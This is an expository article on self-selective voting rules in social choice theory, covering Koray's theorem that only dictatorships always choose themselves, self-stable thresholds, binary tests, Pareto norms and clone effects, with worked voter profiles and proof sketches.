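# Voting rules that choose themselves, and the regress of choosing how to choose

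## What it means to vote on a voting rule

A voting rule is a method that turns the preferences of a group's members into a single choice for the group. The most familiar of many is plurality, also known as first past the post, in which each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. The study of voting rules, social choice theory, goes back to a still unsettled disagreement in eighteenth-century France between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over who ought to win an election with more than two candidates. Two rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, so a group has reason to care which rule it uses, and sometimes it puts the rule itself to a vote.

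Countries sometimes vote on their own voting rules, and *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) gives three cases. In 1918, about 67% of Swiss voters chose to replace a three-round majority system with proportional representation. In 1993, about 54% of New Zealand voters chose to replace first past the post with a mixed-member proportional system. In 2011, about 68% of British voters chose to keep first past the post rather than move to instant runoff.

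Each of those referendums needed a rule of its own. A simple majority was one of several possible rules, even if it may have looked too obvious to discuss. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked when a person would let a group decide a matter instead of leaving it to private action. The answer depends heavily on how the group will decide, since someone might agree to be bound by a unanimous group but not by a bare majority. So the rule has to come first. But choosing the rule is also a group decision, which the group could make in any of several ways, so it needs a further rule, which must itself be chosen, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock called this an infinite regression and avoided it by assuming unanimous agreement at the highest level.

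The regress matters because the rule used to choose a voting rule can determine which one is adopted. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) describes a case from California, where school bond and tax measures needed a two-thirds vote to pass, but voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition, which needed only a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 proposed lowering the requirement to 55%. It passed with 53.4%, which would have fallen short under both the old two-thirds rule and the new 55% rule.

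A draft constitution for the European Union worked differently. Where it required ministers to act unanimously, the European Council could let them decide by qualified majority instead, but only if the Council itself was unanimous. The standard for ordinary decisions was therefore also the standard for replacing it. Much of the theory of voting on voting rules concerns arrangements like this, because they suggest a way to make the regress harmless. If a rule chooses itself, a group that uses it to choose its rule will keep it, and adding another level changes nothing. The question is then which rules choose themselves.

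### Voting rules and their properties

The theory usually assumes that each voter ranks all the options from best to worst, without ties. The list of all voters' rankings in one election is a *profile*. A voting rule, or social choice function, assigns one chosen option to every possible profile. Different sets of instructions can define the same mapping from profiles to choices (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*), so the rule is the mapping rather than the wording of the instructions.

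An example from Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, will serve for most of what follows. Nineteen voters face four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and fall into four groups:

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 5 voters | 6 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c | d |
| Second | c | a | a | b |
| Third | b | c | b | a |
| Worst | d | d | d | c |

The common voting rules treat this profile as follows.

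- Plurality chooses the option with the most first places. That is *d*, with 6.
- Plurality with runoff takes the two options with the most first places and holds a majority vote between them, unless one option already has more than half of the first places. Here *c* and *d* go through, and *c* wins by 13 votes to 6.
- The Borda rule gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it, so that four options earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points on each ballot. The totals are 36 for *a*, 33 for *b*, 27 for *c* and 18 for *d*, and *a* wins.
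- Antiplurality chooses the option that the fewest voters rank last. Nobody ranks *a* or *b* last, so this rule needs a tie-break.
- Condorcet-consistent rules choose the *Condorcet winner* whenever there is one, meaning an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. Option *b* beats *a* by 10 to 9, *c* by 10 to 9 and *d* by 13 to 6, so all of these rules choose *b*.

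A Condorcet winner need not exist. If a third of the voters rank *x* over *y* over *z*, another third *y* over *z* over *x*, and the rest *z* over *x* over *y*, then every option loses to some other by two to one. Condorcet-consistent rules differ in how they handle such cases.

Leaving antiplurality aside, four reasonable rules choose four different winners in Koray and Slinko's profile, but such disagreement may not be typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* entry reports that Michael Regenwetter and colleagues examined data from various real elections and found that many of the standard rules agreed perfectly. When the rules agree, voters who care only about the result have nothing to gain from changing the rule.

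Rules can also be compared by their general properties. A rule is *anonymous* if it treats all voters alike, so the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots. It is *neutral* if it treats all options alike, so if every voter swaps *x* and *y* in their ranking, *x* and *y* trade places in the result too. If F(R) is the option that rule F chooses at profile R, anonymity requires F(πR) = F(R) for every reshuffling π of the voters, and neutrality requires F(μR) = μ(F(R)) for every relabelling μ of the options. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority to change a law is anonymous but not neutral, because it favours the existing law.

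Anonymity and neutrality can clash. Suppose one voter prefers *x* to *y*, another prefers *y* to *x*, and the rule chooses *x*. If the voters exchange ballots, anonymity requires the rule to choose *x* again. But the exchange has the same effect as swapping the names of the options, so neutrality requires it to choose *y*. A rule that is both neutral and anonymous therefore has to break ties by chance, as Hermida-Rivera (2025) notes in *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules*. Theorists who want a definite winner every time usually give up a little anonymity, for instance by letting a particular voter's ranking settle ties.

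A rule is *unanimous* if it chooses an option whenever every voter ranks that option first. This is a weak requirement. A stronger one is that the rule choose only *Pareto optimal* options, where an option is Pareto optimal if there is no other option that every voter prefers to it. A *dictatorship* always chooses the same voter's first choice. It is neutral and unanimous and always chooses Pareto optimal options, and the only property above that it lacks is anonymity.

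### From rankings of options to rankings of rules

The economist Semih Koray gave the question of self-choice its standard form in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000), which asks whether a rule that a society uses to choose among options would also choose itself from among rival rules. Such a vote requires knowing how voters rank the rules, which Koray derived from how they rank the options. In this model, voters know one another's rankings, so they can work out what each rule would choose, and they care only about that choice. If R is the full set of voters' rankings of the options, a voter ranks rule F above rule G exactly when that voter prefers F(R), the option F chooses, to G(R), the option G chooses. These rankings of the rules are the voters' *induced preferences*, and the set of rules on offer is the *menu*.

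In the example, the Borda rule stands for *a*, a Condorcet-consistent rule for *b*, runoff for *c* and plurality for *d*. Putting the names of the rules in place of the options gives the induced preferences:

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 5 voters | 6 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Borda | Condorcet | Runoff | Plurality |
| Second | Runoff | Borda | Borda | Condorcet |
| Third | Condorcet | Runoff | Condorcet | Borda |
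| Worst | Plurality | Plurality | Plurality | Runoff |

Suppose the nineteen voters now use one of the four rules to choose among the four rules. Their rankings follow the same pattern as before, with each option replaced by the rule that chose it, and relabeling doesn't affect how a neutral rule works. Plurality chose *d* from the options, so it chooses plurality from the rules. Borda and the other two rules also choose themselves. Each rule is therefore *self-selective* at this profile and from this menu.

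This does not help a group that has yet to settle on a rule. It will keep whichever of the four it starts with, and the exercise gives no basis for choosing where to start. Self-selection is a test of consistency. Koray and Slinko describe a rule that fails it as rejecting itself "according to its own rationale". That is a reason to be uneasy about the rule, but passing the test is a much weaker reason to favor one.

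Whether a rule chooses itself also depends on which other rules are available. Suppose the voters can choose only between the Condorcet-consistent rule and runoff. With two options, all four rules reduce to a simple majority vote. Ten voters prefer *b* to *c*, so runoff rejects itself by 10 votes to 9. When paired with the Condorcet-consistent rule, the Borda rule also rejects itself by 10 to 9, and plurality rejects itself by 13 to 6.

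Menus of three rules are less predictable. If runoff (*c*) is removed from the full menu, leaving Borda (*a*), Condorcet (*b*) and plurality, the Borda rule no longer chooses itself, even though nobody's opinion of the remaining rules has changed. On the full menu, *a* earned 36 points, 14 of them from ballots that placed it above *c*, while *b* earned 33, only 10 of them from ballots that placed it above *c*. Without *c*, *b* leads by 23 to 22, so the Borda rule chooses the Condorcet-consistent rule.

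Each rule appears on seven menus that also offer at least one of the other three. At this profile, the Condorcet-consistent rule selects itself from all seven, Borda from five, runoff from three, and plurality from only one, the full menu. The Condorcet-consistent rule always selects itself here because *b* beats each rival one-on-one, so removing rivals cannot make *b* lose. It would not have this guarantee at a profile without a Condorcet winner.

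Whether a rule chooses itself depends on the voters' rankings as well as on the menu of rules. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman give five voters a menu containing only plurality and Borda. At first, three voters rank *x* first and *y* second, while the other two rank *y* first and *x* last. Plurality chooses *x* and Borda chooses *y*. Three of the five voters prefer *x* to *y*, so both rules choose plurality, which means Borda rejects itself. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman then change the rankings so that two voters put *x* first and the other three put it last, with each of those three having a different favourite. Plurality still chooses *x* and Borda still chooses *y*, but three voters now prefer *y* to *x*, so both rules choose Borda and plurality rejects itself.

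A majority can even vote for a dictator. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, the first two of three voters rank five options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and the third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. The Borda rule chooses the compromise *b*. If the voters choose between the Borda rule and dictatorship by the first voter, the dictatorship wins by 2 votes to 1, because the first two voters both prefer *a*, which the dictator would choose.

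That result may seem to count against the whole approach, since most people would hesitate to install a dictator for the sake of one decision. Koray and Slinko acknowledge this and cite work by Nicolas Houy in which voters judge rules by their intrinsic merits and may object to dictatorship even when it would benefit them. They reply that voters cannot completely ignore immediate consequences either, and they expect some combined approach to emerge. Induced preferences are best read as an assumption about what voters care about, which is more plausible for a committee making a single decision than for a country writing a constitution.

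Two rules on a menu may choose the same option, and then every voter is indifferent between them. Koray's definition lets each voter's ties be broken in either direction. Each resulting set of strict rankings of the rules, one per voter, is a *dual profile*, and a rule counts as self-selective if it chooses itself in at least one of them. Suppose the menu of four rules gains a fifth, the dictatorship of a voter who ranks *a* first. All nineteen voters are then indifferent between this dictatorship and the Borda rule, which makes 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, dual profiles. The Borda rule chooses the dictatorship if every tie is broken in the dictatorship's favor, but it still counts as self-selective here because it chooses itself when every tie is broken in its own favor.

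This definition is generous, but requiring a rule to choose itself at every dual profile would be too strict. When every rule on the menu chooses the same option, voters are indifferent among the rules, so every possible ranking of the rules is available as a dual profile. A rule that had to choose itself at all of them would have to ignore the voters entirely. Koray called a rule *universally self-selective* if it meets the generous definition at every profile and for every finite menu of neutral rules that contains it. He proved that, with three or more options, dictatorships are the only neutral and unanimous rules that are universally self-selective.

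### Choosing itself, or not being beaten

In Koray's test, a rule is one option among its rivals, has no advantage over them, and must win. Barbera and Jackson instead start with a rule already in force and ask whether enough voters prefer a challenger to replace it under its own terms. Their rules are *thresholds*, the number of votes needed to replace the status quo. They call a threshold *self-stable* if, when it is in force, no other threshold can win enough votes to replace it. Their voters also know less than Koray's. They vote on the threshold before learning which side they will take in later decisions, so they have to judge it by what they expect.

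A rule can survive in this way even if few people would choose it. In a club of nineteen that can change its rules only by unanimous vote, one member can keep the unanimity rule in place even if the other eighteen want majority rule. A lower threshold can also protect an existing rule. In the nineteen-voter example, the Condorcet-consistent rule gathered 10 votes against Borda and 13 against plurality. If the group required two thirds to change its rule, which is 13 votes out of 19, an incumbent Borda rule would survive that challenge and an incumbent plurality rule would be narrowly replaced. Barbera and Jackson aim to explain which constitutions last, and they do not argue that those are the better ones.

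The special place of the status quo also explains why neutrality, which Koray's argument relies on, fits the second test badly. A rule that makes change harder than no change is not neutral, and constitutions contain many such rules. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) draws on both lines of work and drops neutrality for this reason.

The two tests agree when an odd number of voters with strict preferences decide by simple majority between the existing rule and a single challenger. In that case, the existing rule goes unbeaten exactly when the voters choose it. The tests can disagree when replacing a rule takes more than a bare majority, or when voters choose among several rivals at once.

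## Koray's theorem: only a dictatorship always selects itself

In the nineteen-voter example, plurality, runoff and the Borda rule all chose themselves from the full menu of four but rejected themselves from some smaller menus. If a rule chose itself from every menu, whatever the voters wanted, a group using it would never have grounds to abandon it by the rule's own standard. Koray proved that with three or more options, the only unanimous and neutral rules that do this are dictatorships.

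The test needs an exact statement because its treatment of ties matters a good deal. Koray and Slinko fix the set of voters and let the number of options vary, since a rule that chooses among four options today may have to choose between two rules tomorrow. A voting rule here must therefore work for any number of options. A neutral rule ignores the names of the options, so it can also choose among rules. A neutral rule F is *universally self-selective* if, for every profile R and every finite menu M of neutral rules that contains F, there is at least one dual profile Q on M at which F(Q) = F.

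The words "at least one" mean that F passes if it chooses itself under some way of breaking ties, which can differ from one menu to the next. Requiring F to choose itself at every dual profile would exclude even dictatorships.

The treatment of ties matters only when at least two rules on the menu choose the same option. The proof of the theorem relies on menus where each rule chooses a different option, so there is only one dual profile.

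The easy direction of Koray's theorem is that every dictatorship selects itself. A dictatorship chooses the dictator's favorite option, so no rival rule can choose anything the dictator likes better. If ties in the dictator's ranking of the rules go to the dictatorship, it ranks first and therefore chooses itself.

An *anti-dictatorship*, which always chooses one particular voter's last choice, also passes, by the same reasoning in reverse. No rival rule can choose anything that voter likes less, so the voter can rank the anti-dictatorship last among the rules, and it then chooses itself. The unanimity requirement excludes anti-dictatorships. Koray and Slinko show that without that requirement, and with at least three voters, dictatorships and anti-dictatorships are the only neutral rules that pass.

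### A short argument for majority voting

The harder direction is to show that every other rule fails somewhere. For most familiar rules this takes only one example, because they all become a simple majority vote when just two options remain. Suppose nine voters rank three options as follows:

| | 4 voters | 2 voters | 1 voter | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z | z |
| Second | y | z | x | y |
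| Worst | z | x | y | x |

Plurality chooses *x*, which has four first places. Runoff sends *x* and *z* to a second round, where *z* wins by 5 votes to 4. The Borda rule gives *y* 10 points, *x* 9 and *z* 8, so it chooses *y*. There is no Condorcet winner, because *x* beats *y* by 5 to 4, *y* beats *z* by 6 to 3, and *z* beats *x* by 5 to 4.

The group now uses each rule to choose between that rule and one rival. Plurality loses to runoff by 5 to 4, runoff loses to Borda by 6 to 3, and Borda loses to plurality by 5 to 4. A group that kept following its own rule could cycle through the three rules forever.

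Other majority-based rules also reject themselves on this profile, including every Condorcet-consistent rule, however it handles circles. Any rule has to choose *x*, *y* or *z*. If it chooses *x*, it rejects itself in favor of runoff; if *y*, in favor of plurality; if *z*, in favor of Borda. The same problem can arise with any odd number of voters from three upward, because they can split into three groups whose rankings form a circle like this, with each option the favorite of one group. Whatever the rule chooses, some other option beats it, and the dictatorship of a voter who ranks that other option first can serve as the rival.

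Majority-based rules can also fail when there is a Condorcet winner and they don't choose it. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman point out that a majority then prefers the rule that chooses the Condorcet winner, so the existing rule selects that rule over itself. This is why the Borda rule lost to one voter's dictatorship in Koray and Slinko's three-voter example. Borda chose the compromise *b*, which earned 9 points to 8 for the dictator's favorite *a*, although *a* beat every other option by 2 votes to 1.

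### The general proof

Some rules do not decide between two options by majority. A company may weight votes by shares, and a committee may follow its chair unless everyone else disagrees. Such rules might avoid the circle above, so the proof must also cover them. Koray and Slinko prove a more general result, and their argument is shorter if we assume unanimity.

Suppose F is neutral, unanimous and universally self-selective, and that it chooses *a* at profile R. Take any set C of options that includes *a*. Build a menu with exactly one rule for each option in C, using F for *a* and, for every other option, some neutral rule that chooses it at R. Such rules always exist. For example, if the first voter ranks *b* third, then "choose whatever the first voter ranks third" is a neutral rule that chooses *b* at R. No two rules on the menu choose the same option, so the voters rank the rules exactly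 as they rank the options in C.

F must choose itself from this menu. Since F is neutral, it must also choose *a* when the voters choose from C alone. So if R|C is the profile R with every option outside C removed, then F(R|C) = F(R) whenever F(R) is in C. Removing losing options therefore never changes the winner, which is a form of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The Borda rule lacks this property, since removing *c* in the nineteen-voter example changed the winner from *a* to *b*.

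*Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) distinguishes two conditions that are both called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The weaker one, due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, requires the choice from a set to depend only on the voters' rankings of the options in that set. The Borda rule meets it if the voters recount the points for each new set. Self-selection requires the stronger condition, independence of *rejected* alternatives, which also restricts how the choices from different sets relate to each other.

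Under the stronger condition, F must rank all the options at every profile and choose the top one. Suppose F chooses *x* when only *x* and *y* remain, and *y* when only *y* and *z* remain. From all three, F cannot choose *y*, because it would then have to choose *y* over *x* when *z* is removed. Nor can it choose *z*, because it would then have to choose *z* over *y* when *x* is removed. So it chooses *x*, and must still choose *x* over *z* when *y* is removed. F's choices between pairs are therefore *transitive*, meaning that they never form a cycle, and so they rank the options.

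The next step is to find whose preferences decide that ranking. A group of voters is *decisive* if F ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group prefers the first and everyone outside it prefers the second. One such case is enough to show that a group is decisive, because F's choice between two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, and neutrality extends the result to every other pair. The full set of voters is decisive because F is unanimous.

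Any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. To see this, split the group into two parts and consider this profile:

| | First part | Second part | All other voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Everyone in the decisive group prefers *b* to *c*, and everyone else prefers *c* to *b*, so F ranks *b* above *c*. If F also ranks *b* above *a*, then the second part of the group is decisive, because only its members prefer *b* to *a*. If F instead ranks *a* above *b*, then by transitivity it ranks *a* above *c*. Only the first part prefers *a* to *c*, so the first part is decisive.

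Repeating the split must eventually leave a single decisive voter. With a hundred voters, seven splits into near-equal halves are enough. The profile used is Condorcet's circle again. Majority rule gives no winner on it, so a rule that must always produce a result has to make one side of each split decisive.

So far we know only that this voter, *v*, prevails when everyone else disagrees. The last step shows that *v* also prevails when some voters agree. Take any group that contains *v*. Let *v* rank *a* over *b* over *c*, let the rest of the group rank *b* over *a* over *c*, and let all other voters rank *b* over *c* over *a*. F ranks *a* above *b*, because *v* is decisive and everyone else prefers *b* to *a*. It ranks *b* above *c*, because everyone does. So it ranks *a* above *c*. Everyone in the group prefers *a* to *c* and everyone outside it prefers *c* to *a*, so the group is decisive.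 Since this holds for every group containing *v*, F always follows *v*'s ranking, and *v* is a dictator.

### Arrow's theorem and strategic voting

Arrow's impossibility theorem could have shortened the proof once F was known to rank all the options, because the theorem is about methods that turn voters' rankings into a group ranking. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) states it for two or more voters and three or more options. If a method works for every profile, ranks *a* above *b* whenever all voters do, and ranks any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, then it has a dictator. The ranking that F produces meets all of these conditions, so Arrow's theorem would finish the proof. Koray and Slinko say that their argument about decisive groups follows the ideas of Arrow's own argument.

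A related theorem concerns voters who misreport their preferences. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a result they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship if it always names one winner and at least three options can win under it. Sertel and Sanver's *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners* credits the theorem to papers from 1973 and 1975.

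Koray connects self-selection to both theorems. For a unanimous and neutral rule, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to each of these combinations:

- independence of irrelevant alternatives and always choosing a Pareto optimal option;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives and strategy-proofness;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, which means roughly that gaining support never makes a winning option lose.

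Independence is the most important condition here. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman show that a unanimous rule with the stronger form of independence always chooses Pareto optimal options anyway, and the general proof used self-selection only to obtain independence.

Strategy-proofness alone does not guarantee that a rule selects itself, because it does not constrain how the rule's choices from three options relate to its choices from two. For example, a rule that follows the first voter when the number of options is odd and the second voter when it is even is neutral, unanimous and strategy-proof. If there are three options and the two voters have different favorites, this rule chooses the first voter's favorite. But if the voters use it to choose between itself and the second voter's dictatorship, there are only two options, so it follows the second voter and rejects itself.

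For unanimous and neutral rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to independence, so someone who already thinks independence is too much to ask of a voting rule can conclude the same about universal self-selectivity. But independence is often defended on rather abstract grounds, and Koray's theorem gives it a concrete meaning. If a unanimous and neutral rule lets losing options affect the result, then at some profile and on some menu of rules it will select a different rule instead of itself.

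### One rival at a time

Koray's test allows menus of any size, while actual referendums on voting rules usually offer one alternative to the existing rule. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman define a rule as *binary self-selective* if, at every profile, it can choose itself over any single neutral rival. They prove that a neutral rule passes this test exactly when it passes Koray's, even though the binary test looks much easier.

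At a single profile, the size of the menu does matter. In the nineteen-voter example, plurality chose itself from the full menu of four but lost to each rival one-on-one. The equivalence holds only when a rule has to pass at every profile.

A rule that passes Koray's test also passes against every single rival, since the test includes menus of two. For the converse, suppose F passes against every single rival and chooses *a* at some profile. For any other option *y*, some neutral rule chooses *y* there. F must choose itself over that rule, so by neutrality it must choose *a* over *y* when only those two remain. Now suppose that removing some losing options changes F's choice from *a* to *b*. By the same argument, F must choose *b* over *a* when only those two remain. But it chooses *a* over *b* there, so the choice cannot change. F therefore has the strong form of independence, and if it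 is also unanimous and every profile is possible, the general proof shows that it is a dictatorship.

Hermida-Rivera and Kerman's equivalence also covers neutral rules that are not unanimous, and cases where only some profiles can occur. Proving this requires dealing with ties. Suppose F passes every test against a single rival, but on some large menu it never chooses itself, however the voters' ties are broken. Suppose it chooses G in one dual profile on that menu. By independence, F also chooses G when only F and G remain. If the two rules chose different options, F would fail its test against G. So they choose the same option, and every voter is indifferent between them. Swapping F and G on every ballot then gives another dual profile, in which F chooses itself because it is neutral, contradicting the assumption that it never does.

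Limiting each vote to one challenger therefore does not avoid Koray's theorem. But the binary test is far more demanding than any referendum, because it covers every possible neutral rival and every possible set of opinions.

### Are the rival rules too strange?

Koray and Slinko think that universal self-selectivity is too strong, because a rule has to choose itself even when its rivals include the "most ridiculous rules that no society will ever contemplate using". They also say that Koray's proof depends on inefficient rivals, meaning rules that sometimes choose an option even though there is another that every voter prefers. In the last step of the general proof, for example, every voter ranks *c* below *b*, yet the argument requires a rule that chooses *c*.

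Strange rivals also matter in an attempt to weaken the test. Şenocak (2009), in *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions*, adapts an example of Koray's with four voters, in which the Borda rule chooses a Condorcet-consistent rule over itself, and vice versa. A group that approved of both rules might not mind, so Şenocak asks only that each rule in an approved family choose some member of that family, not necessarily itself.

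The result is hardly better than Koray's. Apart from the collection of all neutral rules, the only families that always pass consist of dictatorships, anti-dictatorships or a mixture of the two. But the proof relies on a rule that picks one voter's first choice when the number of options is odd and that voter's last choice when it is even. Şenocak concedes that no modern society would consider using such a rule.

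The objection is fair for the full theorem, which needs strange rivals to rule out strange rules, but it does little to defend the rules people actually use. In the nine-voter example, the only rivals are plurality, runoff and Borda, and every rule that settles two-option contests by majority rejects itself against one of them. Koray and Slinko find that banning inefficient rivals lets only one new kind of efficient rule survive, which always gives a particular voter the worst of the Pareto optimal options.

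The demand that a rule choose itself at *every* profile is easier to dispute. The nine voters had to hold rankings that formed a circle, and two of the three majorities were as narrow as possible. The problem is less serious for a group whose opinions never form circles. *Explorations of self-selective social choice functions* (Ünel 1999) found non-dictatorial rules that pass when voters' preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. The theorem also assumes that a rule always produces a definite winner, and Hermida-Rivera studies a different test for rules that draw lots.

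Since every non-dictatorial rule fails to select itself against some rivals, Altuntaş (2011), in *Measuring Self-Selectivity via Generalized Condorcet Rules*, proposes measuring how self-selective a rule is by which rivals it still selects itself over.

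## Self-selection when the rival rules or the preferences are limited

Koray's theorem requires a rule to choose itself against every neutral rival, whatever the voters want. A group might reasonably require less, either because it excludes some rival rules or because it knows that its members' preferences never take certain forms. Excluding rivals helps very little, but limiting preferences helps a good deal.

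### A norm that limits the menu

Koray and Slinko suppose that a group first adopts a norm, which permits a set of options π(R) at each profile R. The group then considers only rules that always choose a permitted option. Their leading example is Pareto efficiency, which forbids choosing an option if everybody prefers some other one. They use this example because they find it hard to argue with a society that refuses to consider inefficient rules.

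Their main theorem covers any norm that meets three conditions:

- It is neutral, so it treats all options alike.
- It is *hereditary*. If the group narrows its choice to some set X of permitted options, everything in X stays permitted, so π(R|X) = X.
- It is *tops-inclusive*. It permits every option that at least one voter ranks first. And if it ever permits an option that is not Pareto optimal, it must always permit every option that some voter ranks first or second.

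The available rivals must also be varied enough that, at every profile, each permitted option has some rule that chooses it. With three or more voters, a rule that obeys the norm and always selects itself against such rivals must be either a dictatorship or a *π-antidictatorship*, which always chooses one particular voter's worst permitted option. If the norm permits every option, this result is the unrestricted theorem.

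The earlier proof relied on inefficient rival rules. If a norm bans them, the argument can no longer exclude the Pareto antidictatorship. Unanimity excludes the ordinary antidictatorship but not the Pareto one, because if every voter ranks *x* first, *x* is the only Pareto optimal option and the Pareto antidictatorship chooses it.

Here is a small example, in which voter 1 is the antidictator:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
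|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | a |
| Second | b | d | c |
| Third | c | c | b |
| Worst | d | a | d |

All three voters prefer *b* to *d*, so *d* is not Pareto optimal. The other three options are, and voter 1 likes *c* least among them, so the antidictatorship chooses *c*. On a menu with plurality (which chooses *a*) and voter 2's dictatorship (which chooses *b*), the antidictatorship is Pareto optimal, because voter 2 prefers it to plurality and voter 3 prefers it to voter 2's dictatorship. Voter 1 ranks it last of the three rules, so it chooses itself.

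The Pareto antidictatorship can fail to choose itself when a rival rule is inefficient. Suppose the only other rule on the menu is voter 1's ordinary antidictatorship, which chooses *d*. Everyone prefers *b* to *d*, but neither rule on the menu chooses *b*. Voter 2 prefers *d* to *c* and the others prefer *c* to *d*, so both rules are Pareto optimal on this menu. Voter 1 likes the rival less, so the Pareto antidictatorship chooses the rival.

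Koray and Slinko defend the Pareto antidictatorship as a complex arrangement that is always efficient, depends on everyone's opinion and "does not give anybody an unfair advantage". Everyone's opinion does matter; for instance, if voter 3 moved *b* above *c*, everybody would prefer *b* to *c*, and the rule would choose *b* instead.

The fairness claim is much weaker. The rule singles out one voter for bad treatment, and it can treat nearly everyone else just as badly. Any option that somebody ranks first is Pareto optimal, so if the antidictator ranks an option last and one other voter ranks it first, that option wins. In a group of a hundred, the other ninety-eight could also rank it last. In the nineteen-voter example, making any of the first thirteen voters the antidictator leads to *d*, which all thirteen like least. With two voters, the antidictator's worst Pareto optimal option is always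 the other voter's favorite, so the rule makes the other voter a dictator.

The rule also gives the antidictator an obvious reason to lie. If voter 1 reports the ranking *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*, the rule chooses *a*, voter 1's true favorite. So the claim that nobody gains an unfair advantage depends on honest ballots.

A norm could forbid such results, for instance by excluding any option that most voters rank last. But it would then sometimes exclude somebody's favorite, so it would not be tops-inclusive and the theorem would not apply. Koray and Slinko require tops-inclusiveness because they think a constitution that respects individual preferences should never rule out anyone's favorite outcome. This requirement is demanding, and a group that rejects it may have other self-selective rules available.

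### Clones on the menu

The theorem shows which rules could survive under a norm, but not that they always do. Whether a π-antidictatorship survives depends on how the norm handles *clones*, meaning options that are next to one another on every ballot. In an election, a near-copy of a leading candidate can split that candidate's vote and let someone else win. Two rules on a menu that choose the same option are also clones, because no voter ranks anything between them.

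Koray and Slinko call a norm *resistant to cloning* if, whenever some permitted options are withdrawn and clones of others are added, voters can order the clones on their ballots so that the norm permits only the remaining originals. Pareto efficiency resists cloning, because if every voter puts the original above its clones, the clones are not Pareto optimal. The norm that permits only options somebody ranks first and the norm that permits everything also qualify. They prove that under any neutral norm that resists cloning, each π-antidictatorship selects itself against all rivals that obey the norm.

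They also show how this can fail. Suppose the norm permits any option that somebody ranks first or second. Voter 1 ranks four options *a*, *c*, *d*, *b*, and voters 2 and 3 rank them *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*. The norm then permits *a*, *b* and *c*, and voter 2's antidictatorship chooses *c*. Its rivals are plurality, which chooses *b*, and the Borda rule and voter 1's dictatorship, which choose *a*.

Voter 1 ranks both rules that choose *a* above the antidictatorship, which comes third on that ballot and last on the other two. Nobody ranks it first or second, so the norm forbids it to choose itself. If either clone were removed from the menu, the antidictatorship would come second on voter 1's ballot and would choose itself. Under norms of this kind, only dictatorships survive. The same is true if the norm relaxes Pareto efficiency by letting an option stay even when everybody prefers one particular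 other option to it.

Koray and Slinko leave open which other neutral norms resist cloning. They know of only the three above and their mirror images.

### Families of rules that bring companions

Clones also explain an attempt to help ordinary voting rules pass by weakening the test. Şenocak found that letting a rule choose another member of an approved family was not enough, and so weakened the test further. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (Koray and Şenocak, 2024) reports the results.

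The weaker test applies to a family of rules, which consists of every way of breaking ties in some method that can return several winners. The members of the Borda family, for example, all count points in the same way and differ only when options tie. The menu starts with any finite set of rival rules. For each member of the family, it must be possible to add that member and some others from the family so that every added rule can choose itself from the enlarged menu.

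Şenocak's main positive result covers families of scoring methods in which adding an extra last place leaves the points for existing places unchanged. Such a family passes if and only if each place earns strictly more points than the place below it. The Borda family therefore passes, but the plurality family fails because plurality gives second place and last place the same points.

The nineteen-voter example shows what the companions do. There the Borda rule, which chose *a*, rejected itself by 10 to 9 in favor of a Condorcet-consistent rule, which chose *b*. Now add one companion, a second version of the Borda rule that also chooses *a*, and let every voter rank it just below the first. With three rules on the menu, a ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points:

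| | Nine voters who prefer *a* | Ten voters who prefer *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda rule | 2 points each | 1 point each | 28 |
| Condorcet-consistent rule | 0 points each | 2 points each | 20 |
| Companion | 1 point each | 0 points each | 9 |

The Borda rule now chooses itself by a comfortable margin, although no voter has changed their preference between *a* and *b*. Adding the companion lowered the rival on nine ballots without hurting the Borda rule. If the two versions swapped places on every ballot, the companion would choose itself in the same way.

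This escapes the impossibility, but it treats what looks like a defect of the Borda rule as a merit. A faction that can win a vote by adding near-copies of its own proposal can manipulate the vote, and it's hard to see why doing the same with voting rules should count as consistency.

The Condorcet family fails partly because clones give it no such help. Whether one option beats another head-to-head does not depend on what else is on the ballot. In Şenocak's example, six voters split three to three between a, the only Condorcet winner, and b, which loses to c. The menu of rules includes a dictatorship that chooses b, but no rule that chooses c. Every comparison between rules is therefore a tie, and the dictatorship also counts as a Condorcet winner. One member of the Condorcet family breaks ties against voter 1, who dislikes the dictatorship, so that member chooses the dictatorship however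 many companions are on the menu with it. The family of all efficient rules also fails.

### Shorter lists of rivals

The norms above still leave many rival rules, and a group might consider only a few familiar kinds. Koray and Unel (2003) limited the rivals to *tops-only* rules, which use just each voter's top choice, and Altuntaş reports that dictatorships were again the only rules that chose themselves. A dictatorship depends only on one voter's top choice, so dictatorships remain among the rivals, and they still make majority-based rules reject themselves when opinions form a cycle.

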